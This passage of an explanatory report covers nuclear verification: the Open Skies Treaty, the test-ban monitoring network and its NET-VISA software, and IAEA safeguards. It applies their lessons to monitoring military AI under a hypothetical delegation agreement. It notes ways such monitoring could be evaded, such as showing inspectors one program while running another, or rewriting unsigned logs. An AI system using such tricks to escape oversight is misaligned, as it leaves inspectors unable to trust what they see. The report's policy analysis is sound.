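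The first argument was well founded, because other members shared the complaints about Kaliningrad and Georgia. But the United States did not claim a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to justify ending a treaty. It had also avoided formally finding Russia "in violation" in its annual compliance reports until 2018, years after the main restrictions began. The second argument was weaker. Graef calls it far-fetched given the limits on the cameras, and outsiders could not check the evidence because it was classified.

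Twelve European foreign ministers replied that the treaty was still "functioning and useful" and that they would keep pressing Russia to comply. The State Department itself acknowledged that most flights took place without incident. The German institute SWP argued that national satellites could not replace the flights, because few states had any, and that independent observation mattered most to allies in tense regions. Washington could give up the pictures without losing much intelligence, but most of its allies could not.

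Russia then asked for guarantees that the remaining NATO members would not pass pictures taken over Russia to the United States. Graef points out that no one could have verified such a promise, especially with digital files. He thought Russia's real concern was its standing relative to the United States, whose satellites could collect pictures at least as good. Sokov's *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* gives weight to both political motives and the fear of leaks.

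In May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. President Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia in June (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia's exit took effect in December, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The treaty remains in force in 2026 and formally has 32 members. (NTI lists 33, but the treaty had 34 members and two have left.) No count of this year's flights seems to have been published. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) predicted that without Russia the treaty would be largely symbolic, because NATO countries would have to fly over one another or over the few members outside the alliance. Since Finland and Sweden joined NATO, the only members outside it are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine.

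## The test-ban organization's network: from a ground tremor to a shared bulletin

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Governments were then far from agreeing on a treaty to ban all such tests, but the Group kept meeting for twenty years. When the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, an experimental version of its monitoring network was already running.

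### Twenty years of trials before a treaty

Early arguments about a test ban suffered from a lack of shared data. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) gives an example from 1957, when the United States carried out the first fully contained underground test. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked up the signals no farther than 400 km away, then raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested. The Commission wanted to continue testing, so it had a reason to make tests look hard to detect.

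Console, an Italian seismologist who belonged to the Group from the start, credits two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, with the idea for it. After a meeting in 1973, they were convinced that occasional gatherings of experts would achieve nothing, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. The Group's members came from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states.

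At first the Group could exchange very little data. Staff at each station read the day's recordings by eye and sent arrival times and amplitudes by telex, over the network that weather services already used. After small trials in 1980 and 1981, the Group held its first large trial from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries reported to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). The stations were unevenly spread because the Group had to accept whichever ones countries offered.

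The Group could not keep politics out entirely. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) records a split over the Group's future work. Some delegations considered that work "organically linked" to progress on a test-ban treaty, while others thought such questions lay outside the Group's scientific responsibilities. The Group still agreed the following year to hold a second trial.

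That trial covered 42 days of data from April, May and June 1991, with 60 stations in 34 countries. Many stations now sent the recordings themselves as well as measurements taken from them, and Canberra joined as a fourth data centre. The four centres were supposed to produce the same list of events, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins came from all four, and 60% from at least three, as the Group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991). These differences could have arisen without national bias, because about a fifth of the detections arrived late and the centres may not always have had the same data. The centres also left more than half of the detections unmatched to any event.

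The third trial, which began on 1 January 1995, used a single centre in Arlington, Virginia, so there were no longer four lists to reconcile. However, this put the centre on the territory of one of the main parties until the work moved to Vienna. By mid-1996 the trial had used 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, and 60 countries had taken part in some way, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The Arlington centre ran until February 2000 and listed 99,212 events. It then passed its software to the new test-ban organization, the CTBTO, where many of the Group's members went to work.

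Governments considering a delegation agreement could start the same way, by having their engineers practise monitoring AI systems that neither side minds exposing. They could then find out what the methods can detect before having to agree to any limits. The Group's trials suggest that this could take a long time, and that experts using the same rules may still interpret the data differently.

### Four kinds of sensor

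By February 2026, the organization had certified 307 of the 337 facilities in its International Monitoring System, or IMS (CTBTO, 2026). The complete network will have four kinds of station, plus laboratories.

| Type | Planned number | What it records | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground | Underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans | Underwater explosions |
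| Infrasound | 60 | Air-pressure waves too low to hear | Explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gas | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |
| Laboratories | 16 | Samples from the radionuclide stations | Checking the stations' measurements |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound can cross a whole ocean with little loss. The radionuclide stations are slower than the others because the wind has to carry radioactive material to them, but only they can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one.

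### From the station to the bulletin

Vibrations from an underground explosion take about six minutes to reach a seismic station 3,000 km away. Many of the primary stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. The wave reaches some instruments a fraction of a second before others, and the time differences show which direction it came from.

The station's equipment then adds a digital signature, a code it calculates from the recording with a secret key. If anyone alters the recording on its way to Vienna, the signature no longer matches. Primary stations send their data continuously, while auxiliary stations store theirs until the data centre asks for a particular stretch.

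In Vienna, software compares the signal's strength over a short period with its average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software records an arrival, with its time, strength and direction. Wind, waves and traffic can also trigger detections. *NET-VISA*, a paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth on software for the data centre, reports that as many as 90% of detections are false.

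The centre then works out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. It publishes its first automatic list of events after about an hour, using data from the hydroacoustic and primary seismic stations. It uses that list to decide which auxiliary recordings to request. A second list follows after four hours and a third after six, with the auxiliary and infrasound data added.

Human analysts then review the third list, correcting arrival times, adding signals that the software missed, separating events that it ran together and deleting events that never happened. The corrected list becomes the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In the third trial, an event needed recordings from at least three primary stations to be included, according to NORSAR (1995), the Norwegian seismological institute. Some cut-off is unavoidable because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each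 one-unit drop in magnitude, so a slightly lower limit would give the analysts far more work.

Every member state has the right to all the data, from the raw recordings to the bulletin, whether or not it has stations of its own. The 1963 test ban gave its members no such shared evidence.

Member states, not the organization, decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, contrast this with the IAEA's system, where the secretariat makes assessments. Each government therefore needs people who can interpret the data. NORSAR does this for Norway, and its reports on suspicious events go into detail that the test-ban organization's secretariat has no mandate to provide. A country without such an institute gets the same recordings as Norway but may have to rely on someone else's interpretation.

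### Earthquake or explosion

An explosion pushes outwards on the rock in every direction, so its waves are nearly the same on all sides. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes the waves much stronger in some directions than in others. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, a Cold War article, treats this as the basic difference between explosions and earthquakes.

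Seismologists look for several signs that a tremor was an explosion. An explosion first pushes the ground away from the source at every station, while an earthquake pushes at some stations and pulls at others. Explosions also produce surface waves that are weak compared with the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Depth is often the simplest clue, because a tremor that starts 50 km down is deeper than anyone can drill a test shaft.

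These signs can show that an event was an explosion, but mines and quarries set off explosions too. Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactive material. A well-sealed test may release very little of it, and any that escapes may take weeks to drift over a station.

### How small a test can the network find?

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its body-wave magnitude, *mb*, which measures the waves that pass through the Earth's interior. For a test in hard rock, a common formula is

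*mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons of TNT. One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45. The CTBTO puts the network's current limit for identifying an event as consistent with a nuclear test at about 500 tonnes. By the formula, that is a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × (−0.30) ≈ 4.2.

The data centre gave North Korea's first test, in October 2006, a magnitude of 4.1. The formula then gives log₁₀ *Y* = (4.1 − 4.45)/0.75 ≈ −0.47, or about 0.34 kilotons. Most published estimates are higher, between 0.5 and 1 kiloton. The gap is not surprising, because an error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of almost two.

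The type of rock can make an even bigger difference. The constants in the formula fit Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. Seismologists have used 3.92 and 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the signal. With those constants, a magnitude of 4.1 would mean 1.7 kilotons, five times as much. North Korea tested in granite, so the Kazakh constants are the better choice, but even people with the same recording must agree on the geology before they can agree on the yield.

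The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and the organization reported them quickly to its members in special sessions, according to Ringdal and colleagues. The automatic software found even the first test, from 13 arrivals. The formula gives a yield below 500 tonnes for that test, so in some regions the network can apparently detect explosions below its worldwide limit. For the last test, with a magnitude of 6.1, the formula gives about 160 kilotons. Stations detected radioactive xenon after the 2006 and 2013 tests, but not after the 2009 test.

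This is a good record, but North Korea announced every test, so nobody had to convince other governments of a test that the country denied.

A country that wanted to hide a test could try decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. An ordinary underground test crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back. By the usual estimate, this can make the waves up to about 70 times smaller. The United States measured a reduction of roughly that size in Mississippi in 1966, when it exploded a device with a yield of 380 tonnes in a cavity that an earlier test had left in salt.

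Magnitude is a logarithm of wave size, so making the waves 70 times smaller lowers it by log₁₀ 70 ≈ 1.85. A fully decoupled one-kiloton test would have a magnitude of about 2.6 instead of 4.45, far below the network's limit. But the cavity would have to be about 50 metres across, with a volume of some 65,000 cubic metres, and a ten-kiloton test would need ten times that volume. The country would also have to get rid of the excavated material without satellites detecting it, and keep radioactive gas from leaking.

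The problem has become more pressing. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports an American experiment meant to help detect the kind of secret test that Washington alleges China has carried out, most prominently in June 2020. Better sensors are unlikely to settle every dispute about explosions this small. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes a different approach, proposed in 2023 by Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency. The United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to one another's permitted experiments to confirm that no chain reaction took place.

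### NET-VISA: machine inference inside a neutral body

In March 2009 the organization held a workshop on whether machine learning could improve its automatic lists. Its older program, Global Association, dates from the 1990s and searches each point on a grid covering the Earth for combinations of arrivals that could have come from there. Arora and colleagues report that the program missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and that about half of the events it listed were not real.

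NET-VISA, the program that came out of the workshop, starts from probabilities. Let *X* be a possible set of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude, and let *Y* be all the arrivals that the stations recorded. Bayes' rule gives

P(*X* | *Y*) ∝ P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*)

and the program searches for the *X* that makes the right-hand side largest.

The first term, P(*X*), is how likely those events were before anyone looked at the recordings. Arora and colleagues estimated from past data that 4.6 events of magnitude 2 or more occur per hour, mostly where earthquakes have occurred before. The second term, P(*Y* | *X*), is how likely those events were to produce the arrivals the stations recorded. It accounts for each station's sensitivity, the waves' travel times and the rate of false detections. It also counts a station's failure to record anything as evidence, which older methods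 generally did not.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how a station that recorded nothing can change the result. Suppose the odds of an event at a certain place and time are 1 to 1,000 before the program considers any recordings. Two stations have each recorded an arrival that is 50 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. The odds become 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5, and the program keeps the event. If a third station, which would detect such an event nine times out of ten, recorded nothing, the odds fall to 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, and the program drops the event.

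There are too many possible sets of events to check them all, so NET-VISA proposes events that could explain the arrivals, moves arrivals between events and tries 100 small random changes to each event's place, time and size. It keeps the best version and deletes any event that is less likely than noise.

A program that expects events where earthquakes usually happen might overlook a nuclear test where they are rare. Arora and colleagues guarded against this by spreading a thousandth of the location probability evenly over the whole planet. In a run on data from 2013, NET-VISA gave that year's North Korean test a score of 821.5, which included a penalty of only 12.7 for its location. That is reassuring for a test of that size, but the same penalty would matter more for an event detected from only three or four weak signals, because its score would be much lower. A country hiding a test would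 presumably choose a small one.

In their own test on seven days of data, Arora and colleagues found that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older program without adding false ones. Results were similar in routine operation from July 2018 to July 2019, when NET-VISA's list contained 86.4% of the events in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 69.8% for the older program. NET-VISA therefore missed 55% fewer events (13.6% compared with 30.2%).

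NET-VISA did much less to reduce false alarms. Over the same period, 52.5% of the events on its list did not appear in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 55.9% for the older program. Some of the events left out of the bulletin were real but too small to qualify. In another trial, analysts checked 116 extra events that NET-VISA had found in three days of data they had already reviewed. They accepted 42 as real events they had missed and rejected the rest, almost two thirds of the total.

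This is the main reason analysts still check the output. Another is that NET-VISA learns from them, updating its probabilities every week from the last 60 days of their work. Without their corrections it would have nothing reliable to learn from, though it would probably also learn any mistake they made repeatedly.

The organization introduced the program gradually. NET-VISA began running alongside the older software in July 2017, with two analysts trying it out, and all the analysts have used it since January 2018. They review the older program's list first, then the events NET-VISA has added. In 2020 NET-VISA was still a supplement, and public accounts do not make clear whether it has since replaced the older program.

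NET-VISA shows that rival governments can accept machine inference inside a neutral body, though conditions in this case are favourable. The program only suggests events, and any member can check a suggestion against the raw data. Its model is also open to inspection, because it is an explicit set of equations and probabilities. *Model Visualization for NET-VISA* (2013) describes a browser-based tool for examining the model.

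Earthquakes also give the program practice at the work it would do after a bomb test. In 2013 the analysts recorded 42,782 events, nearly all of them natural. An AI intermediary would need similar practice on frequent, harmless events whose true explanation people can establish. Drills in which a military unit secretly lets an AI system make some of the decisions might provide it.

Errors would also have different consequences. When NET-VISA's developers chose the 60-day period, they counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. This makes sense when a false event wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a false alarm could end the agreement if an AI intermediary sent its findings straight to hostile governments.

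### Stations on the territory of the watched

The test-ban treaty is still not in force. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified it, but it needs ratification by all 44 states on a specific list, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, the organization can collect data but cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. It can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were doing so in Namibia, an exercise that the organization's head, Robert Floyd, described in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

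The network has lasted for three decades in this condition partly because it has other uses. Its data help governments warn of tsunamis, and its stations tracked the radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in 2011. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* suggests saving the network by separating it from the fate of the treaty, while admitting that this would be undesirable and politically damaging.

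A more basic weakness is that host countries control the stations. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Seismic and infrasound stations in the IMS recorded the blast. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo followed on 13 August. Radioactive particles in the stations' filters might have shown what kind of reactor or fuel was involved.

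The station operators told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, argued that the accident was none of the organization's business and that sending the data was voluntary. He had a point, since the accident was not a nuclear test and the treaty was not in force. By 20 August, Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and had begun to send the missing data, though the organization had no way to make Russia turn a station back on.

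Digital signatures reveal changes to data but cannot make anyone send it. This is tolerable in seismic monitoring because a host can switch off its own stations but cannot stop the vibrations from reaching stations in neighbouring countries. Activity inside a military computer system leaves no such trace abroad. If a government stopped sending logs from a command centre, an AI intermediary might have no other source for the missing hours. A delegation agreement would therefore need rules for gaps in the data, such as how long a gap may last, who may come to repair the equipment, and when the other side may treat missing data as a violation.

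## IAEA safeguards: counting declared material and looking for what was not declared

The test-ban organization can only rehearse on-site inspections, but IAEA inspectors visit reactors, factories and storerooms all year round. Their basic method is to keep a running account of a country's nuclear material and check whether the material on site matches it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept such checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept far less. Each gives the Agency a list of facilities, from which the Agency picks some to inspect, and the government may withdraw material under agreed rules. For 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened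 across 190 states in 2024*, the Agency could vouch only for material in "selected facilities" in those five countries. Neither Washington nor Beijing has ever accepted the full system at home, so a delegation agreement modelled on it would require more from both governments than they have ever given the IAEA.

### From a declaration to a balance

A country first declares all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It also gives the Agency the design of each facility, so the two sides can agree where in the plant to measure. It then reports what comes in and goes out each month. These rules, and most of the formulas below, come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

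The plant's operator does most of the measuring. Its staff weigh the containers and analyse samples to find out how much of the weight is plutonium or uranium. The Agency checks some of this work with its own instruments but could never afford to do all of it. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment (1995), reports a safeguards budget of about $70 million a year in the mid-1990s for some 900 installations. Equipping one large Japanese plant for safeguards was going to cost tens of millions of dollars.

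Once someone has measured a container's contents, an inspector can seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody needs to measure the contents again. Cameras cover the places where containers move. Together, seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the monitored items have been since the last check. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure everything again, though neither event proves a theft.

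Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but they make some visits without notice. They compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count the containers and measure some of them. About once a year, the operator takes stock of the whole plant and the inspectors check the result.

The last step is the balance. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between what the books say should be there and what the stocktaking finds:

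MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

In a store of sealed containers, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or a missing container. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, MUF is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 350 kg at the end. It should have 400 kg left, so 50 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA judges such gaps against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacturing. The US Department of Energy has said that 4 kg could be enough. The 50 kg unaccounted for is more than six significant quantities, but it would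 not set off an alarm.

### How much plutonium can go missing

A plant handling 8,000 kg a year would typically be a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The Agency expects the measurement error at such a plant to have a standard deviation of about 1%, or 80 kg. Even if nothing is missing, MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

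The Agency has to decide how large a MUF is suspicious. If it sets the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg, an honest plant will set it off in one year out of twenty. The chance of catching a thief depends on how much the thief takes:

| Plutonium taken in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 160 kg | 64% |
| 234 kg | 90% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

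The Agency's goal was a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. At this plant, the balance alone would give a 90% chance only for a loss about 30 times as large. A 95% chance requires a loss of twice the alarm level, or 2 × 1.645 × 80 ≈ 263 kg.

The example is close to a real case. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a researcher at MIT, calculated that the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho could lose up to 246 kg of plutonium a year before inspectors could be 95% sure that the shortfall was more than measurement error. Lyman revisited the estimate in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and argued that the problem remained.

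One remedy is to lower the alarm threshold. Setting it at 66 kg instead of 132 kg would give a 79% chance of detecting a loss of 132 kg, but a plant with nothing missing would then set off the alarm in about one year out of five. Lyman thought this acceptable after the attacks of September 2001, since travellers had accepted more false alarms at airports. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that inspectors who get used to false alarms may stop investigating alarms properly, which could make detection worse than before.

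Another remedy is to take stock more often. With the same 1% accuracy, a monthly balance would cover about 667 kg of plutonium, and a loss of 22 kg in a month would set off the alarm 95% of the time. But a patient thief could take a little each month, and a full stocktaking requires clearing material out of the equipment, so some plants estimate their stocks daily or weekly while running.

Lyman describes how long real discrepancies can last. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator believed it was stuck in the equipment, but its instruments could measure such residues only to within 15%, or about 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the figure to less than 10 kg by late 1996. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked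 liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium over some eight months before the accounting staff saw the first sign of it, even though the plant's managers had advertised a system that tracked material almost in real time.

None of this plutonium is known to have left the plants, and cameras and monitors cover the likely routes out. But these cases show that an inspectorate can calculate correctly and still be unable to tell whether enough plutonium for several bombs is missing.

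A delegation agreement would be easier to audit in one respect, because decisions can be counted exactly. A monitor could compare the number of strikes a unit carried out with the number an officer approved, and the difference should be zero, as with sealed containers. But the monitor could not tell from the count whether officers had simply deferred to the AI, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

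### Which containers to check

A dishonest operator can also make the books balance. If staff take plutonium out of a can and leave the label as it was, the stocktaking will count the can as full and MUF will not change. The only way to find out is to measure the can. Measuring every can would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. To decide how many, the Agency uses the formula

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

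where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number that someone would have to falsify to get the amount in question, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing all of them.

If inspectors check *n* items out of *N*, the probability that they miss any one falsified item is 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that they miss all *D* falsified items is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. Setting this equal to *β* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

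Suppose a store has 200 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kg means emptying 10 cans. If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all 10, then *β*^(1/*D*) = 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.794 and *n* = 200 × 0.206 ≈ 41.1. The Agency rounds up, so the inspectors check 42 cans, about a fifth of the store.

The thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans. Five random checks would then include at least one of those cans nine times out of ten, but only an accurate instrument would show that a can was 10% short. Inspectors therefore need both a quick test for many cans and a precise one for a few. They also have to watch for dummy fuel, and for material that the operator has borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection. An equivalent trick with AI would be to show inspectors one version of a program and run another after they leave.

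An AI intermediary could read every entry in a log without sampling, but it would need to sample for checks that take up people's time, such as interviewing the officer whose name is on an approval. It would use the formula to calculate how many interviews to request.

### Iraq: what was not on the list

Sampling works only on items that the government has listed. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA had reported no violations there before the Gulf War of 1991. After the war, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme, with facilities and nuclear material that Iraq had never declared. Iraq had even made a little plutonium from undeclared uranium fuel at a site under inspection.

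The Agency had been almost entirely right about the declared material, but it had not established whether anything was undeclared, which mattered more. Safeguards specialists now distinguish the correctness of a declaration (whether what it lists is accurate) from its completeness (whether it leaves anything out). States that built a bomb usually relied on secret facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which were outside the NPT at the time, all made their weapons material at sites that were not under safeguards.

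The law was only part of the problem, because the Agency already had the right to ask for special inspections of undeclared places but had never carried one out. Its member governments had not encouraged it to look, and many disliked the idea of similar searches at home. Roger Richter, a former inspector, told the US Senate in 1981 that inspectors had to train themselves to ignore signs of secret work next to the reactor they were visiting.

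In 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the Agency's right to special inspections. It also asked governments to hand over the design of a new facility before they started to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 a longer review led to the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their safeguards agreements.

The protocol requires governments to declare more, including uranium mines and other buildings on nuclear sites. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples there. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures the isotopes in each. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs an explanation. There may be an innocent one, since second-hand equipment can bring particles with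 it.

The Agency also uses AI to help it search public sources. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes a database that collects material such as news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. The software tags each item by country and facility, and an AI model predicts how relevant it is to safeguards. An analyst then confirms or discards the item and corrects the tags. The Agency has also worked on machine-learning tools that pick out the moments a person should look at in its camera footage, most of which shows nothing happening. In both cases the AI narrows down what people need to look at, as NET-VISA does for earthquakes, and staff make the judgement about a country.

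The protocol changes what the Agency can conclude about a country. In one assessment from the early 2020s, reported by the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether 60 others had anything undeclared. For 45 countries with full safeguards but no protocol, it concluded only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

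Confirming that a declaration is complete would be at least as hard for AI as for nuclear material, because software leaves no physical residue for inspectors to sample. Krawec suggests that companies could give a central authority a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre, but considers this hardly feasible until such an authority exists. Even a complete list of chips would not show which decisions a government had handed over to the software running on them.

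### How far inspectors may go

An inspector's right of access depends on the kind of visit.

| Kind of visit | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Agreed points in declared facilities | 24 hours or a week, with some visits unannounced |
| Complementary access (Additional Protocol only) | Anywhere on a nuclear site, and other places where there is a question to settle | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already visiting the site |
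| Special inspection | Further places, including undeclared ones | No fixed period, because the Agency must first consult the government |

During complementary access, a government can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. The government might cover a machine or keep inspectors out of one room. But the inspectors must still be able to find out whether there is undeclared material, and if the government cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way.

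Special inspections are the Agency's strongest right on paper but its weakest in practice, because a government can delay them and nobody can force entry. The Agency can request one when it considers a government's information, including its explanations, inadequate. The Board decided in 1992 that the duty to consult does not let the government ultimately refuse. If it refuses anyway, the director general can report this to the Board, which can refer the matter to the Security Council.

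The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this differently. When one member demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The inspected country must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though they may still have to negotiate what they can see there. A fixed timetable would matter even more in a delegation agreement, because a party can delete a file much faster than it can empty a building.

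### North Korea and South Africa

North Korea took six years after joining the NPT to conclude a safeguards agreement, although the treaty allows 18 months. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors then took samples at its reprocessing plant. One isotope of plutonium slowly turns into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions.

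The Agency now knew that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Other governments had passed on intelligence about two undeclared waste sites that might have provided the answer. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally asked for a special inspection. (A footnote in the Office of Technology Assessment's study gives the year as 1992.) North Korea refused, announced that it would leave the NPT, suspended its withdrawal and then claimed that a unique status exempted it from the normal rules. More than two years later, inspectors still had not seen the sites. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

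The sampling succeeded because plutonium decays at a fixed rate that nobody can change, so inspectors could use the decay to date it. A log of military decisions has no physical property that dates its entries, and whoever controls the log can rewrite it unless the system signed and copied each entry at the time.

South Africa shows what inspectors can do when a government helps. It built a small nuclear arsenal in secret, dismantled it and then joined the NPT. To check that South Africa had declared all its enriched uranium, the Agency had to reconstruct almost 15 years of work at the country's enrichment plant. The plant's staff had focused on output, so they had not kept detailed records of how much uranium-235 was left in the waste. Long shutdowns, including one of two years, made the figures harder to interpret. But South Africa handed over the plant's operating records and let inspectors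 visit every site they asked to see, and the inspectors eventually concluded that its declaration was probably correct.

Parties to a delegation agreement would face a similar problem if they signed it after years of using military AI. Their engineers would have kept logs to fix faults, and these might not record whether a person or a program had made each decision.

### Iran: inspectors without access

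The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA an unusually full view of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and accepted cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the Agency's cameras. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared enrichment plants, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and could no longer rule out that some had gone to a secret plant.

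In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. According to the Agency's figures, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify Iran's stock since the bombing, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports.

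Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the Agency about shortly before the strikes. They were due to visit on the day the bombing started and had to cancel. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that in the three months before the Board met that November, the Agency inspected only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the meeting that the Agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

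Iran says it will not discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens further strikes on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press, which saw the Agency's confidential report. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the Agency's work must stay confidential. It said it remained committed to full safeguards once legal and actual conditions allowed.

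The Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that access is a legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The Board had referred Iran to the Council the month before. The Agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps. Until they return, it cannot conclude that Iran has not diverted any declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The four Western governments also cite Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle prevents a visit to the bombed sites.

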